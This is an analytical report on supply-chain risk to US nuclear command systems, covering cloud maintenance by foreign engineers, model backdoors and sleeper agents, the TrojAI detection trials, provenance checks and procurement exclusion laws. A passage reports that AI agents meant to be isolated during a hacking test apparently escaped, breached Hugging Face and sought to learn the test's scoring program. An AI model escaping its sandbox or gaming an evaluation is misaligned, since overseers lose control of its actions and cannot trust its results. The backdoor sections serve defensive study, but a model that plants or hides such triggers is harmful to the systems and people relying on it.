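For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department, as ProPublica revealed in July 2025. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but much of Microsoft's workforce was abroad. Indy Crowley, who negotiated for Microsoft, told ProPublica that department officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the cloud directly. He said the labour costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. Microsoft instead used contractors to hire "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who would supervise the foreign engineers.

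Engineers in China took on repair requests, met escorts on video calls and sent them the commands to enter into the government's system. One contractor had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and made a clearance the main requirement, with technical skills only preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said escorts would have no idea if a script labelled as a server repair did something malicious. He thought they provided a recording and a witness, and that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

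Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It also cited the escorts' training, an internal process for reviewing requests and automated checks of code. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) said that foreign experts only advised the authorised administrators who did the work. This arrangement is a safeguard if the administrator understands the advice. An escort who pastes in commands without understanding them gives the engineer much the same power as direct access would, although the engineer still risks being discovered afterwards.

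Crowley made a better argument when he said he had asked a federal official whether only US citizens had worked on a product from another government supplier such as IBM, and the official could not be sure. Governments do routinely buy software without knowing who wrote it. But they can review and test a new version before installing it, while a maintenance command takes effect on a live system as soon as someone enters it.

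The arrangement covered unclassified systems, including some with information that directly supports military operations. ProPublica's reporting does not connect it to nuclear command or show that an engineer used it to attack the government. It is relevant to NC3 as a warning about oversight. A former contractor complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024, and DISA's inspector general closed the case and referred the matter to management. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but a copy of its security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China.

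### How the rules changed

Microsoft announced within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). ProPublica reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or have access to the department's systems. In August he sent Microsoft a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation. Investigators were to examine, among other things, whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about", as ProPublica quoted him.

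The department's new rules, issued in September 2025, were less strict than Hegseth's first statement. ProPublica reports that they still allow engineers from foreign countries that are not adversaries. The escorts must now be technically qualified in the system concerned, and cloud companies must log who took part, their countries of origin and every command. The escort requirement addresses the main weakness most directly, because a qualified escort may stop a harmful command before it runs, while a log helps investigators afterwards, which may be too late for a warning system.

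Congress enacted a ban in December 2025, but summaries of the law disagree about whom it covers. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries, even when an American supervises them. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be barred under the first description but not the second. An earlier proposal by Stefanik (2025), *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, referred in its title to anyone who was not a citizen of the United States or an ally, and it defined access widely enough to include learning a system's settings, network layout or security controls. That definition addresses a risk that supervision does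 not remove, since an engineer who never touches a system can still learn how to attack it.

The law requires the defence secretary to brief Congress by 1 June 2026 and then every year for three years. When the president signed it, the Pentagon did not answer questions about the progress of its investigation and audit, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*.

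### Hosted, installed and downloaded models

AI developers offer many of their models only as hosted services. The customer sends a question over a network, and the developer's computers return an answer. The developer can replace the model, alter the instructions it receives with each question, or add filters that block some requests. Many developers let customers keep using a specific dated version for a time but eventually retire it.

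A small change can be hard to notice. Suppose a planning tool gives wrong answers in 1% of test cases and a change by the vendor raises this to 2%. In 100 cases, a tester would expect one error before the change and two after, too small a difference to be good evidence of a change. In 1,000 cases, the expected number rises from 10 to 20. If the tester raises an alarm at 16 or more errors, the test will catch the change about 85% of the time and give a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the vendor doesn't give notice of changes, the customer has to keep repeating the test.

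The government can reduce this dependence by having the vendor install the model on a classified network or by downloading published model weights. The table shows the usual arrangement in each case, though a contract can change it.

| Question | Hosted by the vendor | Installed on a classified network | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who administers the machines? | The vendor or its cloud company | The government, or a contractor's cleared staff | The government or its contractor |
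| Who decides when the model changes? | The vendor | Usually the government, which controls what enters the network | The government |
| What can the vendor see? | Questions, answers and patterns of use, within the contract's limits | Whatever the government or cleared staff pass on | Nothing, unless the software around the model reports back |
| How can the vendor restrict use? | Filters, suspension of accounts, contract terms | Contract terms, trained refusals and any installed filters | Trained refusals, which users may be able to remove, and licence terms |
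| Can the vendor withdraw the model? | Yes, at once | It can end the licence and support, but the copy may keep working | It can stop offering the file, but existing copies still work |
| How do fixes arrive? | As soon as the vendor makes them | After transfer and testing | Only if someone makes a new version and the user installs it |

Installing or downloading a model gives the customer control over when it changes, but does not reveal what its developer trained it to do.

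Public statements do not show which of these arrangements, if any, American NC3 uses. In *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Trevithick (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a panel that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to nuclear forces. Another officer on the panel suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs. Both were describing possible uses, and neither named a model or a supplier.

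Hays and Mineiro explain that NC3 has a day-to-day layer and a smaller "thin-line" that must keep working through a nuclear attack. A hosted model might help with routine planning in the day-to-day layer, but the thin-line cannot depend on a link to a distant data centre. *Bolstering NC3 Emergency Backup Communications* (Groover and Fielden, 2024) proposes using AI to select the most urgent data for a slow backup radio link if satellites fail. That model would have to run on local machines, because the fast connection to a data centre might have failed too.

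### Arguments for and against the cloud

The case for the cloud is strongest for software that is already exposed to the internet. The version of SharePoint hosted by Microsoft did not have the flaws exploited in the 2025 intrusion, so the Energy Department was probably right to credit the cloud with limiting the damage, though it had an interest in playing down the breach. A cloud company can also monitor attacks across thousands of customers and spot a pattern that one customer would miss.

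A Space Force official told DefenseScoop that better security was also the main reason for delivering the FORGE framework before the rest of the system. Old code can be dangerous too, and a team that can rebuild its software in a day can recover from an attack much sooner than one that takes a year.

However, one failure at a large provider can affect many customers. In 2023 Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to enter the mailboxes of senior American officials. ProPublica notes that they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A federal review board blamed security failures at Microsoft. The State Department discovered the intrusion before central monitoring did, using detailed logs for which Microsoft charged extra at the time.

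Government approval is also weaker evidence of security than it may appear. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud products for government use. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* reports that FedRAMP reviewers spent years asking how one Microsoft service protected data moving between servers. In late 2024 they still lacked confidence in the product's security, but FedRAMP approved it with a warning to buyers. FedRAMP relied partly on assessors Microsoft had hired. The product handles sensitive government information, but there is no public evidence that NC3 uses it.

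Congress has since required deadlines for officials who authorise cloud software for the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The deadlines may get overdue fixes into service sooner, but they could also pressure officials into deciding before a vendor has answered their questions.

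Hays and Mineiro accept that mixing commercial and government systems brings clear benefits for most space missions, but consider it "not necessarily optimal for NC3". They worry that the organisations now buying these systems do not focus on nuclear surety, the standard of safety, security and control that leaves no margin for error. Groover and Fielden object to the number of connections, since each exchange of data with another system gives an attacker a possible way in. They acknowledge that some specialists do not consider this a serious worry because they think attacking NC3 would cost too much.

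These objections are mainly to outside control and outside connections, and the government can use containers and automated pipelines without either. It could run the pipeline itself, keep its own copies of the base images and move finished containers to isolated machines after testing. It would then lose the vendor's immediate fixes and central monitoring, and would need enough skilled staff to do this work itself. Programmes that used the same base image would still share its flaws and could fail together.

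## Hidden behaviour in pretrained models, and proof of their origin

A government that runs its own pipeline can put a machine-learning model through it like any other software, but reviewers and scanners will have little to examine. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and a large model has billions of them. An automatic process called training adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers on a set of examples. Nobody can tell from the finished weights how the model will respond to every input.

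Most contractors lack the data and computing power to train a large model from scratch, but they can adapt a pretrained model that somebody else has built. They then depend on people they do not know, as they do when they use an open-source library, but they cannot read a model's weights the way they can read the library's source code.

### From training data to the radar computer

Suppose the contractor wants a model to help sort the radar's tracks into missiles, satellites and debris. The steps in this invented example would be similar for most pretrained models.

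An outside developer first collects training data, often from public sources. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a dataset is spread over many websites and one site's domain registration lapses, the domain's next owner can change what people download from it. When the developer then trains the model, an employee with access to the computers could interfere. The paper cites a Chinese news report that an intern at the technology company ByteDance had sabotaged model training by altering code, though few details are public.

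The developer publishes the resulting base weights on a sharing site such as Hugging Face. The contractor downloads them and trains the model further on its own radar data, a step called fine-tuning. It may then compress the model, for example by rounding the weights to fewer digits, so it runs faster on the radar's computer. Compression changes the weights, so tests of the full-size model are weaker evidence of how the compressed one behaves. Finally, the contractor packages the weights with a description of the model's structure and the code that prepares the radar data.

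An attacker's power depends on which stage of the model's development they can interfere with. Someone who plants false examples in a public dataset controls only a small part of what the model learns from. The developer controls the data, the training program and the random numbers used to start training, and can also edit the finished weights. The most worrying results about detecting hidden behaviour concern a dishonest developer.

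### Malicious code in the file

Some model files contain code as well as weights, and the computer runs that code when someone loads the file. An attacker who adds malicious code to the file can take over the machine before the model produces any output. This is an ordinary software attack, and standard security controls can stop much of it.

Cyber-security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States cover the problem in joint guidance, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. They recommend file formats that can hold only weights and loading options that refuse anything else, and say these rarely have significant drawbacks. Research from 2025 found that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing sites without the sites' security checks flagging them.

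An attacker can also cut malicious code into pieces and hide them among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. Something has to reassemble the pieces before they can run, which gives defenders another chance to stop them. Changes to a model's structure are fairly easy to find because an inspector can compare the structure with a published design. But a file that contains only numbers in a standard structure can still have a backdoor in those numbers.

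### What a backdoor is, and why it can survive further training

A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker has chosen. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) expresses the condition as a function *V*, where *V*(*x*) = 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The model behaves normally when *V*(*x*) = 0 and gives the attacker's chosen output when *V*(*x*) = 1. Testing will not reveal the backdoor if none of the test inputs contains the trigger, however many there are.

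A trigger can be an odd phrase or a small mark on a picture, but it can also occur naturally. Reese and colleagues describe image models that respond to a red car, and language models that respond to a topic however it is worded. In one of their own experiments, a simulated robot changed its behaviour when objects moved into certain positions around it. As with a software implant, isolation would give little protection against a trigger in the sensor data.

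The contractor might hope that fine-tuning will overwrite the backdoor. Training usually changes the weights *w* in small steps:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η*∇*L*

*L* measures the model's errors on the trainer's examples, ∇*L* is the direction in which those errors increase fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. If none of the contractor's examples contains the trigger, the backdoor adds nothing to *L*. Training may still damage the backdoor by accident, but the updates do not specifically target it.

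Experiments support this reasoning. Reese and colleagues summarise work on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to behave helpfully until a trigger appeared and then, for example, to write insecure code. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. In another experiment, researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data for a model's initial training. Three of the four kinds of attack they tried survived later training, but the fourth, meant to switch off the model's refusals, did not persist as well. Further training can therefore help, but it is unreliable.

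### The undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even an inspector with unlimited access to a model cannot always find a backdoor in practice, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

They consider a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two groups. Let *h* be the model that honest training would produce and *g* the backdoored one. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change any input *x* slightly into an input *x*′ that gets the opposite answer:

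*g*(*x*′) ≠ *g*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no practical test can tell *g* from *h*. More exactly, for every test *D* that runs in a reasonable time for the size of the model, the difference

|Pr[*D* flags *g*] − Pr[*D* flags *h*]|

must be negligible. A test that flagged backdoored models 90% of the time would also have to flag honest ones about 90% of the time, which would make it worthless.

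The proof for testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers applies to any classifier. Like most modern cryptography, it assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, much as the XZ backdoor ran only commands signed with the attacker's key. Without the key, a tester has no practical way to find an input on which *g* and *h* differ, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights, who might notice it but still could not trigger the backdoor.

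Their stronger result applies even when an inspector has all the weights and the training data. They proved it for two simple kinds of neural network, each with a single layer between input and output and random weights in its first layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of network, finding the backdoor would be as hard as solving certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers use to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The proof for the other kind assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a large random network of linked points.

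The company needs to alter only about *d*^*ε* of an input's *d* values, where *ε* can be any positive number. For a million values and *ε* = ¼, that is roughly 32, ignoring constant factors. But anyone who compares a single altered input with the original can work out the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives identical answers but cannot be changed by the usual kind of further training. A contractor who tried to fine-tune such a model would soon notice that it was not changing. An attacker could avoid detection by protecting only the part with the backdoor. The researchers left open whether backdoors hidden even from someone who has the weights can survive further training.

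The theorem rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model. It does not show that most backdoors are hard to find, or that anyone has planted one of this kind. The proof for inspectors with full access also does not cover large language models, which have a far more complicated structure. Still, a government buying a model from a company it distrusts cannot treat a clean scan as proof that the model has no backdoor.

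### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may not need to find a backdoor to get rid of it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their starting point is an old method for getting correct answers from a faulty program. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results:

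(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*) = *x* + *y*

All three answers will be right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with different random numbers, the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* would gain little, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

This works because the right answer to one addition can be calculated from the right answers to others. To do the same for a model, somebody must know a similar rule that the right answers follow. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that backdoors can be removed if the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. They proved the same for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, which reach an answer in a few steps. They make no assumptions about the model, which may come from an attacker,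 but they show that no such method can work without assumptions about the data. Nobody has shown that the difference between a missile and debris on radar follows a rule this simple.

A cruder defence in the 2022 paper is to add random noise to several copies of an input and average the model's answers. This cancels a trigger that is small compared with the noise. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

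Kaneko's result is more encouraging, but it applies only to an attacker who works entirely through the labels of the training examples. Such an attacker relies on ordinary training to teach the model to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, can train a trigger recogniser the same way. If the attacker's model misses at most 5% of triggers and misfires on at most 5% of other inputs, the defender's recogniser will also be wrong at most 5% of the time. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

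This does not contradict the 2022 theorem, which assumes an attacker who controls the random numbers or the weights. It also does not address how to detect a backdoor in the first place. The defender needs examples of the trigger. These may be available after an attack but probably not before one, and the operators of a warning system could not count on still having a chance to use them by then.

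### The TrojAI trials

The best evidence on how detectors perform comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. IARPA paid several teams to build detectors that examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor. The detectors had no access to the original training process, and customers who buy or download a model usually don't either.

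The US standards institute, NIST, ran the tests. During the programme, the testers trained 19,264 models, ranging from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion weights. About half had backdoors. In each round, the teams received some labelled models to practise on, while NIST kept the test models on its own computers and ran the teams' detection programs on them without an internet connection. The programs therefore had to work automatically on models the teams had never seen. NIST provided fewer practice models in later rounds, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

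NIST eventually scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Most detectors belonged to one of two families. Weight analysis calculates statistics from the weights, such as their average and spread, and learns from labelled models which values suggest a backdoor. It is quick and never has to run the suspect model, but it needs similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. It searches for a small change *δ* and an answer *t* such that

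*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t* for most inputs *x*

where *f* is the model. If one small change produces the same answer almost every time, the model may have a backdoor. The search can be very slow. Several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours on an object-detection model, which locates and names things in a picture, while the test allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University got this down to a few minutes by discarding unlikely combinations early.

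The table gives scores that the teams report in their own chapters.

| Type of model | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detectors (three rounds) | Weight analysis | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Agents trained by reward, such as simulated robots (two rounds) | Weight analysis | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Language models for specific tasks | Weight analysis | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | Weight analysis | 0.75 |
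| Object detectors, same round | Trigger inversion | 0.93 |
| Large language models | A search for the attacker's chosen output | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did well on most of the smaller models but tended to do worse on larger ones. A likely reason is that an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes in a large model. The team that measured this trend warned that different model designs are hard to compare.

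The perfect score for large language models needs more caution than any other figure in the table, because the round had only 12 test models. The backdoors also suited the winning program, BAIT, which searches for fixed sentences. Each backdoor made the model produce a fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words. BAIT averaged 0.98 in a larger trial of 125 models, but its developers had fine-tuned most of them. A backdoor that made a model slightly too confident in a false alarm would not produce a fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

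Reese and colleagues' own summary is much gloomier than BAIT's scores. They call large language models "a security crisis" and say that the huge number of possible inputs, together with triggers based on concepts or context, makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The trials don't support so strong a claim, since BAIT worked on the backdoors it was tested on. But the concern about subtler triggers is reasonable, and the trials give little reason to think a scanner would find them.

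The detectors also adapted poorly to unfamiliar models. When the testers ran detectors from each of three image-model rounds on the other rounds' models, several that had done well in their own round did badly, although one team's programs improved from round to round. Moving from images to text took substantial new work. The contractor with a one-of-a-kind radar model would have few similar models to calibrate a detector with. If the contractor had adapted a public model, an inspector could compare the two versions, which makes weight analysis much easier, but the comparison would not reveal a backdoor already in the public version.

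### Natural faults and incomplete repairs

Trigger inversion can flag a model that nobody has sabotaged, because it can detect faulty shortcuts the model learned from its data as well as planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". For example, a model whose training images show cows only in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovered the shortcut could use it like a planted trigger.

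TrojAI also tested ways to repair models. It scored them by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *U*₁/*U*₀

*A* is the proportion of triggered inputs on which the attack works, and *U* is the model's score on normal tasks. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. A method that halved *A* and reduced *U* by a tenth would score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

On image models, one team reached a fidelity of 0.97, with triggers working only 7% of the time and the models keeping nearly all their accuracy. Large language models were much harder. The best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52, only slightly above the 0.45 scored by an example program from NIST. With that entry, the triggers still worked in 66% of cases. Another entry cut this to about 40%, but the models' average score on a standard multiple-choice test fell to 25%, the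 score expected from guessing.

Reese and colleagues list the complete removal of hidden behaviour as an unsolved problem. Even when a repair seems to work, a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. Discarding a suspect model would be safer for a nuclear command system, provided the programme had a replacement from a different source.

They also ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks, and they say that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers outside research. According to the joint guidance, adversaries are already poisoning training data. Both can be true, because poisoning can degrade or bias a model without adding a trigger. But the detectors struggle with subtle backdoors, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety.

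### Why most flagged models may be clean

About half of the TrojAI models had backdoors, but the proportion among real models is probably far lower, so more of a detector's warnings would be false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government screens 1,000 models and 10 of them have backdoors. Its detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag about 59 models, of which only 9 would have backdoors.

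The detector will flag 9 of the 10 bad models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. If half of the models had backdoors, as in TrojAI, the same detector would be right about 95% of the time when it flagged one. If only one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, it would be right about 0.2% of the time.

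The detector is still useful, because a flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 15% and a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%. A government with plenty of alternatives could reject all 59 or so flagged models and lose about 50 clean ones. But one backdoored model would still pass, along with about 940 clean ones.

A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Both detectors would then flag about 8 bad models and 2 or 3 clean ones, so a model flagged twice would be bad about 77% of the time. But a government that rejected only those models would let about two bad ones through. If it rejected every model that either detector flagged, it would catch nearly all ten bad models but also reject about 97 clean ones. In practice, two detectors may well make the same mistakes, because a natural fault or an unusually subtle backdoor could cause errors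 in both.

The 90% figure would also be too optimistic against a skilled attacker. NIST published practice models and ran a public leaderboard so that outside researchers could improve their detectors. An attacker can likewise test a backdoor against published detectors and release the model only once those detectors fail to find it.

### Hashes, signatures and ingredient lists

Buyers cannot tell whether a model is safe by inspecting its weights, so they also look for evidence of where it came from and what people did to it. Hashes and digital signatures work on model files as they do on other software, and a signature can show who released a model.

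Neither shows how the model will behave. A developer who had unknowingly used poisoned data would still sign the model. NCSC New Zealand and its partners likewise warn that these checks do not cover changes that someone made to a dataset before publishing it.

The developer's signature also no longer applies once the contractor adapts the model, because fine-tuning and compression each produce a new file with a different hash. The contractor has to sign each new version and record which earlier file it came from. Without that record, someone could swap in a different model between two stages, and the final signature would still be valid.

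An AI bill of materials extends the software ingredient list to models. The agencies advise buyers to look for one that lists the training data sources and the model's known limitations. If it also names the base model, it can help trace a backdoor in that model, just as a software list helps trace a flawed library. But many developers will not say exactly what data they used, and a list can be accurate even if a dataset it names has been poisoned.

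Training records can provide stronger evidence. A developer could keep hashes of all the data, the exact training program and its settings, the starting random numbers, and copies of the weights at regular intervals. An auditor could then rerun part of the training from one saved copy and check whether it produces the next. The random numbers must be in the record because, as the 2022 theorem shows, tampering with them can be enough to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that one dishonest server cannot control the result.

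The agencies also recommend reproducible builds, but these are much harder for a large model than for an ordinary program. Repeating the training would cost about as much as the original run. AI processors may also add numbers in a different order on each run, and the resulting rounding differences can change the final weights. Two runs without tampering may therefore produce files with different hashes. An auditor would have to decide how much difference to accept, and an attacker could make changes within that limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues add that checking the computation is not enough when the company running the training also supplies the expertise, because it may have chosen the data and the training procedure too.

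Much of the agencies' other advice is ordinary good practice, such as quarantining outside data, testing each new version and keeping a register of approved models. They also suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, which may disrupt hidden malware and some backdoors, but the sleeper-agent experiments show that this is unreliable. Their most useful suggestion for a warning system may be to train several models on different data and investigate when their outputs differ. This resembles the American rule that two different kinds of sensor must detect an attack, but it would give much less protection if all the models started from the same base weights.

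The guidance is for any organisation that uses AI, and each one decides which measures matter most. A nuclear programme could reasonably demand more, for example by refusing any model whose developer will not provide full training records. That would exclude many of the most capable commercial models.

### The Hugging Face breach

All these checks depend on where the buyer gets the file and the evidence about it. Many people get both from Hugging Face, whose security had already caused concern before 2026. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz had found weaknesses that let them reach other customers' private models, and that an attacker with such access could have altered models.

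In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. OpenAI then found that its own AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking skills, had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. It thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. That aim would not require altering anyone's model, but it does not prove that the files were left unaltered.

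The files themselves can provide better evidence. A user who recorded a model's hash before 11 July can check whether the current version still matches it. A hash published only on Hugging Face is less useful, because an intruder who could replace the model might also be able to replace the hash. A developer's signature gives better protection if the developer kept the private key elsewhere and users got the matching public key from another source. A copy that a government downloaded before the attack and kept on an isolated network would have been out of the intruders' reach.

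## Laws and buying rules for excluding risky suppliers

Inspection can miss an altered chip, a software implant or a model backdoor, so a buyer may decide to avoid a supplier it distrusts. A private company can usually do that without explanation, but a federal official normally has to hold an open competition, and a losing bidder can ask why it lost and challenge the decision. Congress has therefore passed several laws that let officials exclude a supplier for security reasons, in some cases without telling it why.

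### Routine vetting

When the Kansas City plant needs a new source for an electronic part in a warhead, the contractor that runs the plant for the NNSA first uses public records to check who owns and manages the candidate. It also checks whether the candidate can make the part to the required standard. A company that passes goes on an approved-supplier list, and the contractor audits it periodically. If the contractor suspects a link to a foreign government, the Energy Department's intelligence office can investigate further. In its 2016 review of nuclear purchasing, GAO reported that the plant made or bought more than 100,000 parts a year, so the contractor makes most decisions about suppliers.

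Because the contractor is a private company, it generally does not have to tell a rejected supplier its security reasons. It can also often end a subcontract without cause if it pays some compensation.

Federal officials have less freedom to exclude a supplier. They may sign contracts only with a "responsible" supplier, and can argue that a risky one does not qualify. They can also suspend a supplier, generally for up to 18 months, or debar it, generally for up to three years. But NNSA officials told GAO in 2018 that a supplier could challenge any of these decisions, and that officials might have to reveal intelligence to defend them.

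### The formal powers

The table lists the stronger powers. The two laws in title 10 use essentially the same definition of supply-chain risk, which covers only risks posed by an adversary.

| Power | Who decides | What they must find | How far it reaches | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's enhanced procurement authority (10 U.S.C. 6327) | The energy secretary, who can delegate to the head of the NNSA | A significant risk of subversion by an adversary, and no reasonable milder remedy | The department's contracts and subcontracts for nuclear weapons and other covered systems | None |
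| Pentagon authority (10 U.S.C. 3252) | The defence secretary or a service secretary, on advice from senior officials | Much the same | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Yes, unless the secretary has withheld the reasons |
| Exclusion by one agency (41 U.S.C. 4713) | The head of any executive agency | A risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate the technology, and no reasonable milder remedy | That agency's technology contracts and subcontracts | Yes, in the D.C. Circuit appeals court |
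| Government-wide order (41 U.S.C. 1323) | The defence and homeland security secretaries and the director of national intelligence, each for their own group of agencies | The same broad risk, usually on the advice of an interagency council | Contractors and subcontractors, who must check a public list of orders | Yes, in the same court |
| Ban by statute | Congress | No formal finding | Depends on the statute | Mainly on constitutional grounds |

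National security systems include those used to command military forces, so the Pentagon authority covers NC3. The energy secretary can also use the single-agency power, according to guidance from the Department of Energy (2022).

All these powers depend on someone knowing that the supplier is in the supply chain. An order against a software company has little effect on a radar if nobody realises that a subcontractor three tiers down used the company's library in it.

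### The authority that nobody used

Congress created the energy secretary's authority in December 2013. GAO reviewed it in 2016, 2018 and 2019, and found each time that nobody had used it.

In 2016 the department did not yet have a process for using the authority. Officials expected to need it rarely, because the contractors who bought most weapon parts could already reject suppliers without explanation. In 2018, NNSA officials said the agency's direct purchases of supplies made up less than 10% of its budget. They thought the authority might help with some of those purchases, such as radiation monitors that the NNSA installs abroad and sometimes has to buy from local vendors.

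By 2018 the NNSA had considered using the authority once, against a maker of security software that it believed a foreign government had compromised. Before the NNSA decided, the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove the company's products and Congress banned them. GAO does not name the company, but the order and ban were those against Kaspersky, a Russian firm.

Officials had identified several software companies with ties to foreign countries of concern, but told GAO in 2019 that they probably would not use the authority against them. They said that getting the secretary's approval could take six months or more and delay the purchase. The exclusion would then apply to only one procurement, so the company could keep its existing contracts and bid for the next one. The authority therefore went unused partly because milder methods worked and partly because it was too slow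 and narrow for the cases that worried officials.

In December 2021, Congress extended the authority to 31 December 2028, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Enhanced procurement authority to manage supply chain risk*. The 2019 review had given its expiry date as 30 June 2023. Congress had already responded to the officials' complaints by amending the authority in January 2021. GAO credits that amendment to proposals the NNSA sent to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2020. The secretary can now delegate the decision and can bar a supplier from all new covered contracts and subcontracts for up to two years. Under the current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Procurement Authority to Manage Supply Chain Risk*, this longer ban does not remove a supplier from work it already has.

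It is unclear whether anyone has used the authority since 2019. Congress ended GAO's duty to report on it that December, and the secretary can keep the reasons for an exclusion secret.

### When there is no other supplier

The power to exclude a supplier is of little use if no other company makes the part. In that case, a plant's contractor may consult the NNSA and decide to accept the risk, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025). To watch for such problems, the contractors and about 80 working groups use commercial software that checks suppliers and tracks the market. They also advise the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, since an approved supplier can suddenly become foreign-owned.

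GAO's main criticism was that the NNSA told Congress too little. Officials named eight priority risks to the industrial base, including scarce equipment and dependence on foreign minerals. The agency listed four of them in its annual plan for 2024 and seven in its 2025 plan, where it gave remedies for only three. It did not rank the risks in either plan. GAO recommended clearer reporting of the risks and of any money or powers needed to deal with them. The NNSA agreed in principle with the first recommendation, on risks, and accepted the second, on money and powers. These risks mostly concern shortages rather than sabotage, but a shortage can push a buyer towards a supplier it would otherwise reject.

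James Wolff, the NNSA's chief information officer, gave a more recent example at a conference in September 2026. A small firm hired to examine vendors had found what he called an "incredible risk" in a company that supplied the agency with a system. Earlier checks had missed it. According to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency's top IT official*, he said the NNSA was dropping the vendor, but that much of the government and the economy still depended on it. He did not name the company, say what the risk was or identify the legal power the agency was using. He also complained that vendors leave customers to manage too much of the risk, and that the agency sometimes learns of a vendor's breach from the news.

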